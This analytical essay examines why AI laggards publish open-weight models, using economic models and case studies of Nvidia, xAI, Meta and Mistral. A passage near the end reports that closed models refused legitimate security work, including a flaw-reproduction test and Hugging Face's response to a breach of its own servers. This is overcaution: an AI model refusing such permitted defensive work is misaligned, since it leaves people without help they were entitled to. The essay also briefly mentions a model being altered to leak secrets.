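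OpenAI's own price cuts may explain more of the shortfall. After August, Luna would have needed five times as much use to bring in the same revenue, so use could have grown a lot while revenue stayed flat. OpenAI was still competing on price on 26 October, when it released GPT-6.1 Terra and promoted its low price, as 凤凰网's *亏了800亿的Anthropic冲刺IPO，其最大对手却想学DeepSeek了* (2026) reports. If open models pushed OpenAI into those cuts, they contributed to the shortfall even if they took none of its customers. But OpenAI also had closed rivals to undercut, and it hasn't published separate figures for prices and volume.

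The total also combines different trends within the company. OpenAI told Fortune that the annualized revenue of its business division doubled in the third quarter. Programmers and large companies are the customers best able to switch to an open model, so losses to open models should appear in that division first. The doubling gives no sign of such losses, though it doesn't rule them out.

### Lost sales, slower growth and cheaper tokens

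A leader can lose sales to an open model, grow more slowly than before, or sell more tokens at a lower price. These outcomes look alike in a headline but have different consequences.

Nagle and Yue roughly estimate the sales that closed developers lost directly to open models. They calculated what users of open models would have paid if they had instead used the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. The extra spending would have equaled 1.0% to 3.5% of all revenue on OpenRouter. Closed developers would also have collected the 4% of revenue that went to open models, so their revenue would have been roughly 5% to 8% higher.

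This estimate assumes that closed models would have cost the same without open competition, so it leaves out the effect on the leaders' prices, which could easily be larger. It also dates from 2025, before GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and covers only a marketplace whose customers are unusually open to alternatives.

Slower growth is much weaker evidence of a loss. If Anthropic had grown by 144% again in the third quarter, its revenue would have reached $28.2 billion, $11.2 billion more than it earned. No company of that size can keep more than doubling every three months, so most of that difference would have existed even without competition. But growth also slowed in dollar terms, with Anthropic adding $6.8 billion of quarterly revenue in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third.

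Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the weaker quarter mainly to the company's models. Users disliked several versions of Opus, OpenAI's Astra impressed them, and Fable's rules on keeping customers' data caused problems. He adds that demand may also be lower in the summer. These are one close observer's judgments, and he doesn't list open models among the causes.

According to Anthropic's accounts, as reported by Nolan, lower prices on new versions of its models and discounts in its contracts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so growth in use and other factors must have added about $6 billion, of which the lower prices and discounts offset roughly a tenth.

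The price cuts reduced profit proportionally more than revenue, because they didn't lower the cost of serving customers. With another $600 million of revenue and the same costs, Anthropic's adjusted margin would have been about 18% instead of 15%. Expensive computing reduced the margin by more than the price cuts did, but other costs grew more slowly than revenue, which offset much of the decline. Despite the lower margin, adjusted profit rose from about $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion.

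This calculation overstates the cost of the cuts to the extent that lower prices led customers to use Claude more. Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may have forced Anthropic to charge less, but the prospectus figure doesn't separate open competitors from closed ones. Open models therefore cost Anthropic at most $600 million that quarter through new price cuts and discounts. That amount excludes revenue lost from customers who left and from price rises Anthropic never made, such as the one it had planned for Sonnet 5.

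## Why a laggard gives its model away and how to tell its motive

A laggard that publishes its weights lets every host compete with it for customers, so it gives up income that it could have earned from a closed model. It may gain more than that in other ways. Once it has trained the model, publishing pays if

model income given up < gain to its complements + gain from adoption, talent and feedback + value to it of the leader's loss

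The income a laggard gives up is the difference between what it would earn from a closed model and what it can still earn from an open one, for example by selling access alongside other companies that host it, as Moonshot does. Its complements are its other products that sell better when models are cheap. A free model can also attract users, help the laggard hire researchers who want others to see their work, and bring in improvements from outside developers.

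Only the last term is rent denial, and it is usually much smaller than the leader's loss. Suppose a release costs the leader $1 billion, and the laggard gains 10 cents for each dollar the leader loses because the leader can no longer outbid it for engineers and chips. The term is then worth $100 million. A government that sees the leader's country as a rival might put a higher value on each dollar the leader loses.

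### When rent denial decides the matter

Suppose publishing would cost a laggard $200 million in model income. It would gain $150 million from complements, adoption, talent and feedback, and it values the leader's loss at $100 million. It publishes, because the combined $250 million exceeds the income it gives up. If it didn't care about the leader's loss, it would keep the model closed. The other rows of the table change one number at a time (all amounts are in millions of dollars).

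| Case | Income given up | Other gains | Value of leader's loss | Publishes? | Would publish without rent denial? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 200 | 150 | 100 | Yes | No |
| Weaker model | 120 | 150 | 100 | Yes | Yes |
| Larger complement | 200 | 220 | 100 | Yes | Yes |
| Smaller stake in the leader's loss | 200 | 150 | 40 | No | No |
| Stronger model | 300 | 150 | 100 | No | No |

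If the laggard values the leader's loss at $100 million and expects $150 million in other gains, rent denial changes its decision only when publishing means giving up between $150 million and $250 million in income. The laggard publishes in three of the five cases, but would have published in two of them anyway. It may therefore welcome the leader's loss even when that isn't why it released the model.

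The inequality leaves out the cost of training because the laggard has already spent that money, but a firm still deciding whether to train a model has to count it. If training cost $500 million, the $250 million in the starting example would not justify training a model just to give it away. A firm without a large complement is therefore more likely to spoil a leader's market with a model it trained for some other purpose.

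### Commoditize your complement

Joel Spolsky, a software developer, explained on his website Joel on Software (2002) why large public companies were paying teams of programmers to write free software. He argued that demand for a product rises when its complements become cheaper, so a company gains by pushing the price of its complements towards the "commodity price", which is what many sellers of identical goods would charge. IBM, for example, was becoming a consulting company, and cheap business software left its customers with more to spend on consultants.

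In the starting example, a cloud business could account for all $150 million of the other gains. If the business keeps 30 cents of each dollar of sales, the free model would have to bring in $500 million of extra sales to produce that gain.

A company can also give away the wrong layer. *Laws of Tech*, an essay that collects cases of Spolsky's principle, includes his criticism of Sun Microsystems. Sun sold computers, but it developed Java, which made its hardware easier to replace by letting the same program run on any manufacturer's machine. An AI developer that sells only access to its model takes a similar risk when it publishes the weights, unless users or feedback later make up for the lost sales.

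A firm can deny a rival rents and sell more of its own complementary products at the same time. In the 1980s the computer maker DEC backed the X Window System, free graphics software for Unix workstations, explicitly to "reset the competition". DEC's strategists feared that Sun's own graphics system would become the standard and give Sun control of the market. DEC contributed money and engineers and formed alliances with smaller companies until X became the standard instead. This denied Sun a rent, and DEC profited because competition moved towards hardware, where it was strong and had computers to sell.

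Lambert, in *Interconnects*, doubts that many AI developers have such a business reason. He thinks most companies building open models do so out of hope, principle or generosity, and that the complement argument is hard to follow through on, even for a company as large as Meta.

### Why laggards leave the spoiling to others

Every laggard benefits when the leader's rent falls, but only the one that publishes gives up income. In the starting example, publishing costs the laggard a net $50 million before it counts the benefit of the leader's loss. Suppose five laggards are in this position and one release is enough to cause the leader's full loss. The laggard that publishes gains a net $50 million and the other four gain $100 million each, so all five would rather wait for another to publish.

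Economists call this a volunteer's dilemma. If the laggards decide at the same time, cannot coordinate and all follow the same strategy, each publishes with a probability that leaves the others indifferent between publishing and waiting. For n laggards this gives

chance that nobody publishes = (net cost of publishing ÷ value of the leader's loss)^(n ÷ (n − 1))

If a release has a net cost of $50 million and a value of $100 million, the chance that nobody publishes is 25% with two laggards and 42% with five. More laggards make a release less likely, even though more firms would benefit from it.

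The problem is worse if each laggard values the leader's loss at only $40 million. Then nobody publishes, because whoever did would lose $10 million. Yet if one did, the five together would gain $200 million at a net cost of $50 million. A government that cares about all five could pay one of them to publish. The laggards could also share the cost, as software companies did with Apache, a free web server that competed with Microsoft's. *Laws of Tech* quotes an account in which no single company could match Microsoft's money, but each participant in Apache got a better server at a much lower cost than it could have alone.

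A firm with a large enough complementary business doesn't need help to publish its model, because its other gains exceed the income it gives up. Pure spoiling, in which a firm publishes only to reduce the leader's rent, should therefore be rare unless a state pays for it. The main exception is a model that nobody would buy, which costs almost nothing to publish but probably won't hurt the leader much.

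Free riding is a smaller problem when models differ. If one laggard's model is good at programming and another's at translation, each release takes a different part of the leader's rent. Leaders also launch new models every few months, so a single release can't hold down their rents for long.

### Publishing as a weapon in patent races

Most of the economics of strategic disclosure concerns patents. An invention can be patented only if it goes far enough beyond what is already public, so a firm can block a rival's patent by publishing its own research. Parchomovsky (2000), in *Publish or Perish*, argued that a firm about to lose a patent race may do better by publishing so that nobody gets the patent. In one example, a firm publishes the design of a chip that is 5% faster than existing ones, which prevents its rival from patenting one that is 10% faster.

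Lichtman, Baker and Kraus (2000), in *Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System*, worked out when this "spoiler strategy" pays. In their model the laggard publishes if

v > p × (1 − a) × x

Here x is the value of the patent and a is the fraction of that value left after publication. The laggard has a chance p of overtaking the leader and winning the patent. It can earn v from products the patent no longer covers. The right side is therefore the laggard's expected loss from lowering the value of a patent it might have won.

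If the patent is worth $100 million and publication reduces its value to $60 million, a laggard with a 10% chance of overtaking the leader gives up an expected $4 million by publishing, and one with a 30% chance gives up $12 million. In the model, publication also destroys some value overall, so neither firm can earn more than $20 million from the unprotected products. A laggard with more than a 50% chance of winning would give up more than that, so it would never publish.

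Lichtman and colleagues concluded that spoiling would rarely be attractive, because a laggard that is still in the race usually prefers a small chance of a large prize. American law at the time also protected the first inventor from most late disclosures. If a threat to publish was credible, they thought the leader might pay the laggard to stay silent. The deal could fail if the two disagreed about the patent's value, if there were several laggards, or if it broke antitrust law.

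The patent mechanism doesn't carry over to AI, because published weights only limit the price of a leader's better model and don't stop the leader from selling it. But the cost of damaging a prize the laggard might win partly carries over, because today's free model will also limit the price of the laggard's own next model. Suppose the next lead will be worth $3.6 billion, as in the earlier example, and a free model would cut that by 10%. A laggard with a 10% chance of taking the lead should add $36 million to the income it gives up by publishing. In the starting example, that raises the total to $236 million, and the laggard still publishes. With a 30% chance, it should add $108 million, and it keeps the model closed.

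### Publishing to gain time

A firm can also publish during a race it still hopes to win. Baker and Mezzetti (2005), in *Disclosure as a Strategy in the Patent Race*, point out that publication raises the standard for a patent, so the race lasts longer. Baker, Lichtman and Mezzetti (2000), in an earlier version titled *Disclosure And Investment As Strategies In The Patent Race*, also point out that a longer race gives a trailing firm a better chance to catch up. Firms do publish in fields where they also seek patents. Baker and Mezzetti calculated that one in six patents issued to IBM between 1996 and 2001 cited IBM's own earlier disclosures.

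In AI, buyers rather than a patent office decide how much better a new model has to be. A new closed model must beat the best free one by enough to justify its price. If the leader needs two more months of training to do that, the laggard gains two months. This effect is weaker than in patent races because the leader can keep selling its current model at a lower price and continue its research. It might even spend more on research to restore its advantage.

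*Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, 2004) models a leading firm that publishes to persuade a follower to quit. Publishing shows that the leader is committed to the project, but it also helps the follower. Each firm's early results have a score between 0 and 1, and the value of its finished product is equally likely to fall anywhere between that score and 1. Finishing costs c, and if both firms finish, competition reduces each product's value to a fraction α of what it would otherwise be.

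For example, suppose finishing costs 0.4, α is 0.6 and the follower's early score is 0.2. The follower's product would be worth 0.6 on average, but competition would reduce that to 0.36, which is less than the cost of finishing. The follower therefore quits if it expects the leader to continue. Now suppose the leader has a score of 0.8 and proves its commitment by publishing.

| Share of the gap that publication closes | Follower's new score | Expected value with competition | Follower's decision |
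|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.26 | 0.378 | Quits |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.45 | Continues |

The more a disclosure helps the follower, the more the leader relies on secrecy. Published weights help a follower more than almost any other disclosure, because the follower gets a working model. A developer that wants to discourage rivals would do better to announce its plans and publish test scores. Gill cites a study of 123 important software products from 1985 to 1995, which found that software companies announced 60% of them at least six months before launch.

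Pacheco-de-Almeida and Zemsky (2012), in *Some like it free*, give another reason for an innovator to help its rivals, which is that it can then develop its technology more slowly and at lower cost. A rival that expects to learn from the innovator can save money by waiting to copy it instead of developing its own version at the same time. The innovator then has less reason to hurry, and in the model it also reaches the market later. Hurrying can be expensive. By one estimate, finishing Intel's 386 chip two weeks sooner would have added $8.6 million to a $200 million project. In the paper's example, AMD waited and imitated Intel's chip designs while Intel shared them. After Intel stopped sharing, AMD began developing its own chips in parallel, which hurt Intel's profits.

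Their argument depends on the publisher being ahead. An AI leader has little reason to stop work and wait for a weaker model, although it might wait for a particular technique that it expects a laggard to publish. The assumptions fit better when the laggard waits for the leader, as it must if it depends on distillation.

In all these models an open release slows an AI leader only indirectly, by reducing what its next model can earn. A free model may affect other laggards more, because they lose their market and have no lead to protect them.

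### Who publishes

Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, compared 86 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. If a model scored 10 points higher than the best open model available at the time, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to publish it. Once Habibi accounted for this lead, the score itself made almost no difference. For-profit developers were 14 to 18 percentage points less likely to publish than other developers. Among for-profit developers, Google, Meta and Microsoft were 21 percentage points more likely to publish than the rest.

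These are correlations, and they predate the strong Chinese releases of 2025 and 2026. They fit the inequality, because a developer with a large lead gives up more income by releasing its model, and a large technology company has more complements.

Habibi also modeled the choice for a technology company that owns a share of all the software products that could use its language model. The company can sell access to the other software producers, or it can publish the model and let everyone's use improve it. It publishes if its lead over the best free model is below a threshold and otherwise keeps the model closed. A small company has few products that would benefit from faster improvement, so it prefers to sell access. A very large one can improve the model by itself. Companies between these extremes are the most willing to publish.

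A strong free model also makes developing another one less worthwhile. In Habibi's model, development is profitable for both small and large companies when free models are poor, but only for large companies when free models are good.

Habibi also found evidence of the gain from feedback. After Meta released its first LLaMA model in February 2023, about 6,400 language model researchers increased their activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Their activity rose by 40% to 140% compared with that of about 4,800 programmers outside AI, depending on the method and the period. The rise was smaller but still clear in data that ended before OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. Contributions to public projects rose mainly among academics and didn't clearly change among industry researchers. Habibi excluded Meta's employees, so the rise came from outsiders, but the study doesn't measure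 how much Meta gained from their work.

Laggards publish their models and leaders mostly don't, but this is weak evidence that laggards want to hurt leaders, because the same pattern can arise without that motive. Habibi models a company that gains nothing from a rival's loss, yet it publishes when its lead is small and stops when its lead is large. Qiu and colleagues get a similar result when they assume that a fully open developer earns only a reputation. The better its AI model is to begin with, the more the developer prefers to keep it closed.

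### Telling the motives apart

Better evidence comes from choices that a developer would make differently depending on its motive. The table shows what to expect from a developer with only one motive, although real developers often have several.

| Evidence | Selling a complement | Gaining users, talent and feedback | Cutting the leader's rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer holds back | The complement, but little of the model | Often its best model or some paid features | Possibly data and methods, but not its best weights |
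| When it publishes | When it has more of the complement to sell | When a release will attract the most attention | As soon as possible after the leader's launch |
| Whether hosts must pay | No, if they use its complement | Possibly, once the model is popular | No |
| What it does after catching up | Keeps publishing | Often closes its best models | Closes its best models |
| What it does if an equal free model exists | Publishes if its own model sells more of the complement | Publishes to keep its users | Leaves the cost to others |
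| What its documents discuss | Sales of the complement | Downloads, hiring and improvements | The leader's prices and revenue |

Timing matters to a spoiler because the leader's rent builds up month by month. If the leader in the earlier example expects a six-month lead, a matching model released after two months costs it $2.4 billion, while one released after five months costs it only $600 million. But an early release also attracts more attention, so timing is a weaker test than it may seem of whether the spoiler wants to deny rent or gain users.

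Fees are better evidence of motive, because a developer that charges hosts makes it harder for them to compete with the leader on price. Moonshot's license requires large hosts to make a separate agreement. This is more consistent with wanting income from the model than with only wanting to lower the leaders' prices.

A change of policy after catching up suggests that openness was a means to an end, but not which end. In 2000 the publisher of the game *Dungeons & Dragons* let other companies use its core rules, expecting to sell more of its own rulebooks. According to *Laws of Tech*, the plan seems to have worked. In November 2022, after the game's revival, the publisher tried to replace the license, but a coalition of other companies forced it to back down. The publisher had wanted adoption and sales of a complement rather than a rival's loss, yet it still tried to reduce openness once it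 had succeeded.

A laggard that only wants to reduce the leader's rent has little reason to publish a model that is only as good as an existing free one, because it can free-ride on that release. A developer that wants its own users or sells a complementary product may still publish, so a redundant release suggests one of these other motives.

Documents can be the strongest evidence of motive, especially internal plans, emails disclosed in court and filings that carry penalties for false statements. DEC's stated aim for the X Window System is evidence of this kind. Public statements are weaker evidence because every developer has reason to describe its openness as generous. The absence of such documents proves little, since lawyers may advise a company not to write down that it wants to damage a competitor.

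Suppose an observer starts with a 10% estimate that a developer publishes its model mainly to cut the leader's monopoly profits. If developers with that motive are twice as likely as others to publish within a month of the leader's launch, one release in that period raises the estimate to only 18%. An internal memo that was 20 times as likely to be written if the developer had that motive would raise the estimate from 10% to 69%.

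### Nvidia's Nemotron models

Nvidia sells the chips that most AI developers use to train and run their models. It also publishes a family of models called Nemotron, which trail the leaders' best, so Nvidia counts as a laggard in models even though it leads in chips. Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro* reports that more than 500 technical staff work on Nemotron.

Nvidia holds back very little. It has published the weights, training data, training recipes and software for training on large groups of chips, according to 量子位's *英伟达400亿押注开源，边卖铲子边挖矿* (2026). Companies that only host models don't need the data and recipes, but other companies can use them to train and adapt their own models, and they need chips to do so.

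鲍 (2026), in *英伟达开源战略升级*, summarizes Nvidia's plan as giving away the model and charging for the computing. Nvidia doesn't need fees from hosts, because it earns money whenever they buy its chips to run Nemotron. It also has a reason to want more buyers, since its accounts for the quarter to April 2026 show that three direct customers provided 54% of its revenue (21%, 17% and 16%). Some of these customers may be distributors or computer makers that resell the chips, so the figures don't show how many final users depend on them.

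Large buyers also have reason to design their own chips. 鲍 reports that Amazon has nearly a million of its Trainium 2 chips serving Anthropic's Claude, and that Google also makes chips for training and running models. A custom chip suits a company that runs a few models at huge scale, while the thousands of companies running different models are more likely to buy Nvidia's general-purpose chips.

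Nvidia therefore gains if work moves from the leaders to many smaller users, but it doesn't necessarily gain when the leaders earn less. Suppose customers pay a leader $1 billion for a model that costs $400 million to serve. If the leader spends half of the serving cost on Nvidia's chips, and half of its $600 million margin on more of them for training, Nvidia receives $500 million. If the customers move to hosts that charge $400 million for the same work and spend 90% of it on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia receives only $360 million. It receives more than before only if the lower price leads customers to use at least 39% more tokens.

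These numbers are invented, but they show that denying its own customers monopoly profits could cost Nvidia money. Its strategy makes more sense as a bet that open models will increase GPU use, which is how Liang (2026) interprets it in *Nvidia bets on open models to lift GPU usage*. Nvidia presented its new Nemotron 3.5 Decision model partly as a way to lower computing use, but a model that needs less computing per task can still raise total use if it makes many more tasks worth doing.

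The timing also fits an effort to sell chips better than an effort to undercut a leader's launch. Nvidia announced Nemotron 4 Super on 1 December 2026, at its own conference in Washington, but doesn't plan to release it until early 2027. The announcement followed a fall in the price of renting chips in Asia. *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super* (Martindale, 2026) connects the announcement with Nvidia's wish for customers to run models locally, and customers who do so need their own chips.

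Nvidia has also kept publishing models even though strong free ones already exist. In August 2026 it agreed to pay the start-up Poolside $6 billion for a non-exclusive license to its model-building technology and planned to hire more than 100 of its engineers. 量子位 describes the deal as an attempt to compete with DeepSeek and Kimi K3. If Nvidia only wanted lower prices for the leaders' models, it could have left the expense to Chinese developers. But Nvidia also sells chips, and if it keeps 75 cents of each extra dollar of chip sales, it would recover the license fee after $8 billion of additional sales. A firm without a complementary product like chips would find the same expense very hard to justify.

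Nvidia gains partly through cooperation and feedback. Since March, it has run the Nemotron Coalition, which contributes data and expertise to Nemotron 4. The coalition's first eight members included Mistral, Perplexity and Thinking Machines. Bao adds that training large models helps Nvidia find weaknesses in its hardware early enough to improve the next chips.

It is uncertain how Nvidia would act after catching up. Nemotron 3 Ultra was briefly the strongest American open model in June 2026, and Nvidia responded by planning a larger open one. But Nvidia has not yet had a model that could earn a leader's rent. Under the inequality, it would keep publishing its models if it expected to earn more from extra chip sales than from selling access.

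### xAI's older Grok models

xAI has published models mainly after they were out of date. On 17 March 2024 Elon Musk's company released the weights of Grok-1 under a license that let anyone use them commercially, including hosts. It released only the base model, without the further training that turned it into a chatbot. In August 2025 it published Grok 2.5, which Musk described as its best model of the previous year. By then xAI was selling Grok 4.

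Publishing a model that the company has already replaced costs it very little income, so a small gain in reputation or goodwill is enough to justify the release. It also takes little from the leader's monopoly profits. When xAI published Grok 2.5, stronger free models such as DeepSeek's R1 had been available for months. Grok 2.5's license also barred users from training other AI models with it. That restriction protects xAI from competitors, whereas a firm trying to undercut the leader would want as many developers as possible to catch up.

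Musk had a clear reason to want OpenAI to lose income. He sued the company on 29 February 2024, accusing it of abandoning its founding commitment to openness, and xAI published Grok-1 less than three weeks later. The release made it harder for critics to object that his own company's models were closed, so reputation is at least as plausible a motive as denying OpenAI monopoly profits. xAI kept closed the newer models that could have taken more of OpenAI's income, which suggests that it expected to gain more from them as products than from OpenAI's loss.

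## Meta and Mistral

Unlike xAI, Meta gave away its newest models for more than two years. It launched the Llama family in February 2023 and made Llama 2 free for commercial use that July. Fortune (2023) contrasted the release with Google and OpenAI, which kept their models confidential. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said he expected a more open ecosystem to produce more progress. But Meta kept its new Muse Spark model closed in April 2026, then published a version of it in October. The French company Mistral has also offered both open and closed models, but it depends on revenue from AI customers, whereas Meta is funded by advertising.

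### Llama and the income Meta gave up

In a July 2024 letter defending open models, quoted in The Daily Star, Zuckerberg said that Meta differs from closed developers because selling access to models is not its business. He was implying that Meta gave up little income by releasing its models openly.

That explains why Meta lost little by publishing, but not what it gained. Meta can also improve its apps and advertising with a closed model, so its advertising business alone doesn't give it a reason to publish. The gain has to come from other people's work on the model. On an earnings call later that year, Zuckerberg said that openness made Meta's products better than they would be if the company were "on an island" with a model nobody else had standardized on. Habibi's finding that outside researchers became more active after the first LLaMA release fits this account.

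Meta did earn some money from Llama, however. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a lawsuit over the company's use of pirated books as training data, the plaintiffs' lawyers disclosed in a filing that Meta takes a percentage of what hosts earn from the model (*Meta has revenue sharing agreements with Llama AI model hosts, filing reveals*, 2025). Zuckerberg had told investors in April 2024, three months before his letter, that Meta should get part of the revenue if Microsoft, Amazon or Google resold Llama, and that it had started making such deals.

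A revenue share raises the lowest price at which a host can break even:

lowest price = serving cost ÷ (1 − Meta's share of revenue)

If a job costs 80 cents to serve and Meta takes 20% of the host's revenue (an invented figure), the host has to charge at least $1. A company that cared only about pushing the leaders' prices down would have let the host charge 80 cents.

The Llama license clause that ConductAtlas reproduces requires a company with more than 700 million monthly users to request a separate license, which Meta can refuse. Google and Microsoft are far above that threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic were below it when Meta first wrote the clause, and they had little use for Llama anyway. The clause therefore protected Meta against other giant platforms and let it charge big cloud companies, which could otherwise have offered Llama cheaply to the leaders' customers.

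Llama 4's terms excluded more potential users. The license text collected by AboutCode doesn't grant companies based in the European Union rights to the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. These companies could use finished products that contained the models but couldn't build such products themselves, so they had one fewer alternative to the leaders' models.

The same lawsuit made some of Meta's internal forecasts public. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Meta forecasts AI will rake in $460B to $1.4 trillion in revenues* (2025) reports that in June 2024 Meta expected generative AI to bring in more than $2 billion of revenue in 2025. That was about 3% of the $60 billion or more that Meta planned to invest that year, mostly in data centers and AI, so the letter was right that Meta didn't depend on this income yet.

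Meta forecast that its total generative AI revenue in 2035 would be between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion. As in the patent models, a company that hopes to earn that much has reason not to reduce the potential profits by releasing its AI models openly. The comparison is loose because Meta's forecast includes revenue that depends on advertising, which cheap AI models could increase even though they would hurt sales of model access.

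### The closed Muse models and the promise of August 2026

Llama 4 had a poor reception in 2025. Quartz's *A little-known Chinese AI startup shook Wall Street* calls the product of Meta's Llama effort too slow and unwieldy for most people, and reports that the company then moved its teams to closed systems. Hypebeast's *Mark Zuckerberg Outlines Vision for Personal Superintelligence in Public Letter* reports that Zuckerberg had already suggested that July that Meta would think harder about what to publish. Meta also spent heavily on a new laboratory and hired Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI.

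Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026. It later opened its own API and launched Muse Code, a programming tool that competes with Claude Code and Codex. Meta now had income from its models that it would give up by publishing them, which had largely not been the case in 2024.

On 10 August Meta published Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a laptop. Zuckerberg's essay *The Future is for Everyone* appeared the same day. Meta also said it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026) calls the company's most advanced model on the market. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that Meta promised the weights within a few weeks.

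Meta kept the promise after 66 days. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) announced the release on 15 October. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) explains that the company started from Muse Spark 1.2 and added safety training to make up for the loss of the protections in its own services. However, Meta no longer gave away its best model. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that it had recently launched a stronger one, Muse Wonder, which it wants to keep proprietary.

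| Date | Model | Weights published? | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Yes | Companies with over 700 million monthly users need permission |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Yes | The same, and no multimodal rights for EU companies |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | No | |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Yes | Permissive license |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Yes | Hosts with over $20 million in annual revenue need an agreement |
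| By October 2026 | Muse Wonder | No | |

The $20 million threshold is the same as in Moonshot's license for Kimi K3. Developers who adapt Muse Spark Open or build it into their own software pay nothing, so the condition applies to companies that would compete with Meta's API. *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists five hosts the day after the release, all charging $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. At those prices, a task with 100,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens costs 21 cents, compared with 60 cents for K3 and 80 cents for OpenAI's Sol at its September price, if all three use the same number of tokens. The release could therefore push the leaders' prices down significantly despite its license.

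### What Meta's changes of course suggest

Advertising alone can't explain why Meta closed its models, because it had the same advertising business in 2023, when it published them, as in April 2026, when it didn't. By 2026, it could hope to earn more from the model itself. The argument that Meta releases models because they complement its advertising therefore explains its openness only while the company has little to sell.

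A wish to cut the leaders' monopoly profits explains even less well why Meta kept Muse Spark closed for six months. Anthropic was earning more than ever that spring, so there had never been more profit to deny. Meta may have left the undercutting to Chinese developers, who were already publishing strong models, but that would not explain why it joined them in October, when the free competition was even stronger. On a programming test that Riley reports, Kimi K3 scored 85 and two other Chinese models also beat Muse Spark Open, which scored 76.4.

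Muse Spark Open still beat every rival Meta listed on a test of choosing and using software tools. It was also a clear improvement for American companies that won't use Chinese models. It scored 61.8 on a test of agentic work, about twice as much as two American open models, Thinking Machines' Inkling (31.1) and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra (27.2).

A search for users, feedback and attention fits the whole sequence better. Meta released its models openly while it was building a following, tried to sell them once it had a new team, and returned to open release when its closed models had not caught up. Nolan suggests that it wanted to regain momentum, reassure investors and gain a political argument for support from users and government. Holding back Muse Wonder also fits, since a company can attract attention by publishing one strong model and still sell a stronger one.

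Meta offers a steep discount in exchange for feedback. Vercel's *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor* offers the same weights as Muse Spark 1.2 for $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens, on condition that Meta may train on everything the customer sends and receives. At those rates, the 21-cent task costs 1.4 cents, a fifteenth of what hosts charge for the open version. Customers with confidential work can't accept those terms. For everyone else, the closed model undercuts the leaders by more than the open one does, so Meta didn't need to publish weights to push prices down.

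Zuckerberg's essay is more about power than money. PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in its 6,542 words and no mentions of advertising. That omission is weak evidence of motive because the essay is a public appeal. Zuckerberg told investors in April 2024 that advertisements might appear in conversations with AI, and the essay promises billions of people free versions in which Meta could place them.

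*Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) contains the passage closest to rent denial. Zuckerberg writes that most other laboratories build AI for companies and governments, so if they lead, large institutions will gain power at the expense of individuals. He plainly doesn't want them to lead, but Meta could prevent that by building a better closed model, and he doesn't propose to lower the other laboratories' prices or profits.

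### Mistral's open and closed models

Arthur Mensch, who had worked at Google DeepMind, founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, both from Meta. Its first model, Mistral 7B, and the larger Mixtral, which followed in December, were both open. In February 2024, Mistral kept its new flagship, Mistral Large, closed and sold it partly through Microsoft's cloud. It published the weights of Mistral Large 2 that July, but only for research, and companies that wanted to run the model commercially on their own machines had to buy a license. Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, was closed, but Mistral Large 3, released that December, was free for commercial use.

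Mistral's releases roughly follow the rule in Habibi's model, in which a developer publishes when its lead over the best free model is small. Mistral kept Large closed when it was well ahead of the free models of early 2024. It published Large 2 a day after Meta published Llama 3.1 405B, and Large 3 when Chinese developers were already giving away models at least as good. Medium 3 is an exception, which Mistral kept closed even though DeepSeek had already published strong models.

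Mistral began selling access to a preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and released the weights on 29 October, so it was the only seller for 23 days. The company says it used the time to test the model with security specialists, selected partners and state authorities. It also kept training the model. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that the score on one programming test rose from 28% to 41%, which matched Z.ai's GLM-5.3 but was far below the 60.9% of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

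The preview cost over four times as much per task as open models of similar ability. According to Mistral, the finished version needs 47% fewer tokens per task than GLM-5.3. If so, it can cost up to 89% more per token than GLM-5.3 (1 ÷ 0.53 ≈ 1.89) without costing more per task.

### What Mistral sells

The main reason Mistral gives for releasing its models openly is that customers should not depend on a supplier that can cut them off. Pierre Stock, its vice president of science, told Nolan that customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare ask first for continuity. In June 2026, an American export-control order had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for nearly three weeks. A customer that has already downloaded a model's weights can keep using the model during such an order.

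Suppose a bank would lose $1 million for each week without its model and expects a 5% chance each year of a three-week suspension. Its expected loss is $150,000 a year. If the bank could use an open-weight model instead, the most a closed developer can charge it is $150,000 a year less than if access to its model were guaranteed, even if the open model is no cheaper to run.

The second reason concerns security work, which closed models often refuse because it resembles an attack. Mistral cites a test in which a model must reproduce a real software flaw and then repair it. Large 4 scored 82%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused. In July the staff of Hugging Face, the site where developers share models, were responding to a breach of their own servers when Anthropic's models refused much of the work. The staff switched to a model from Z.ai, a Chinese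 company. Customers who want open weights may therefore choose a Chinese model over Mistral's. Stock argues against that choice, saying that Beijing could restrict exports and that a developer could alter a model to leak secrets.

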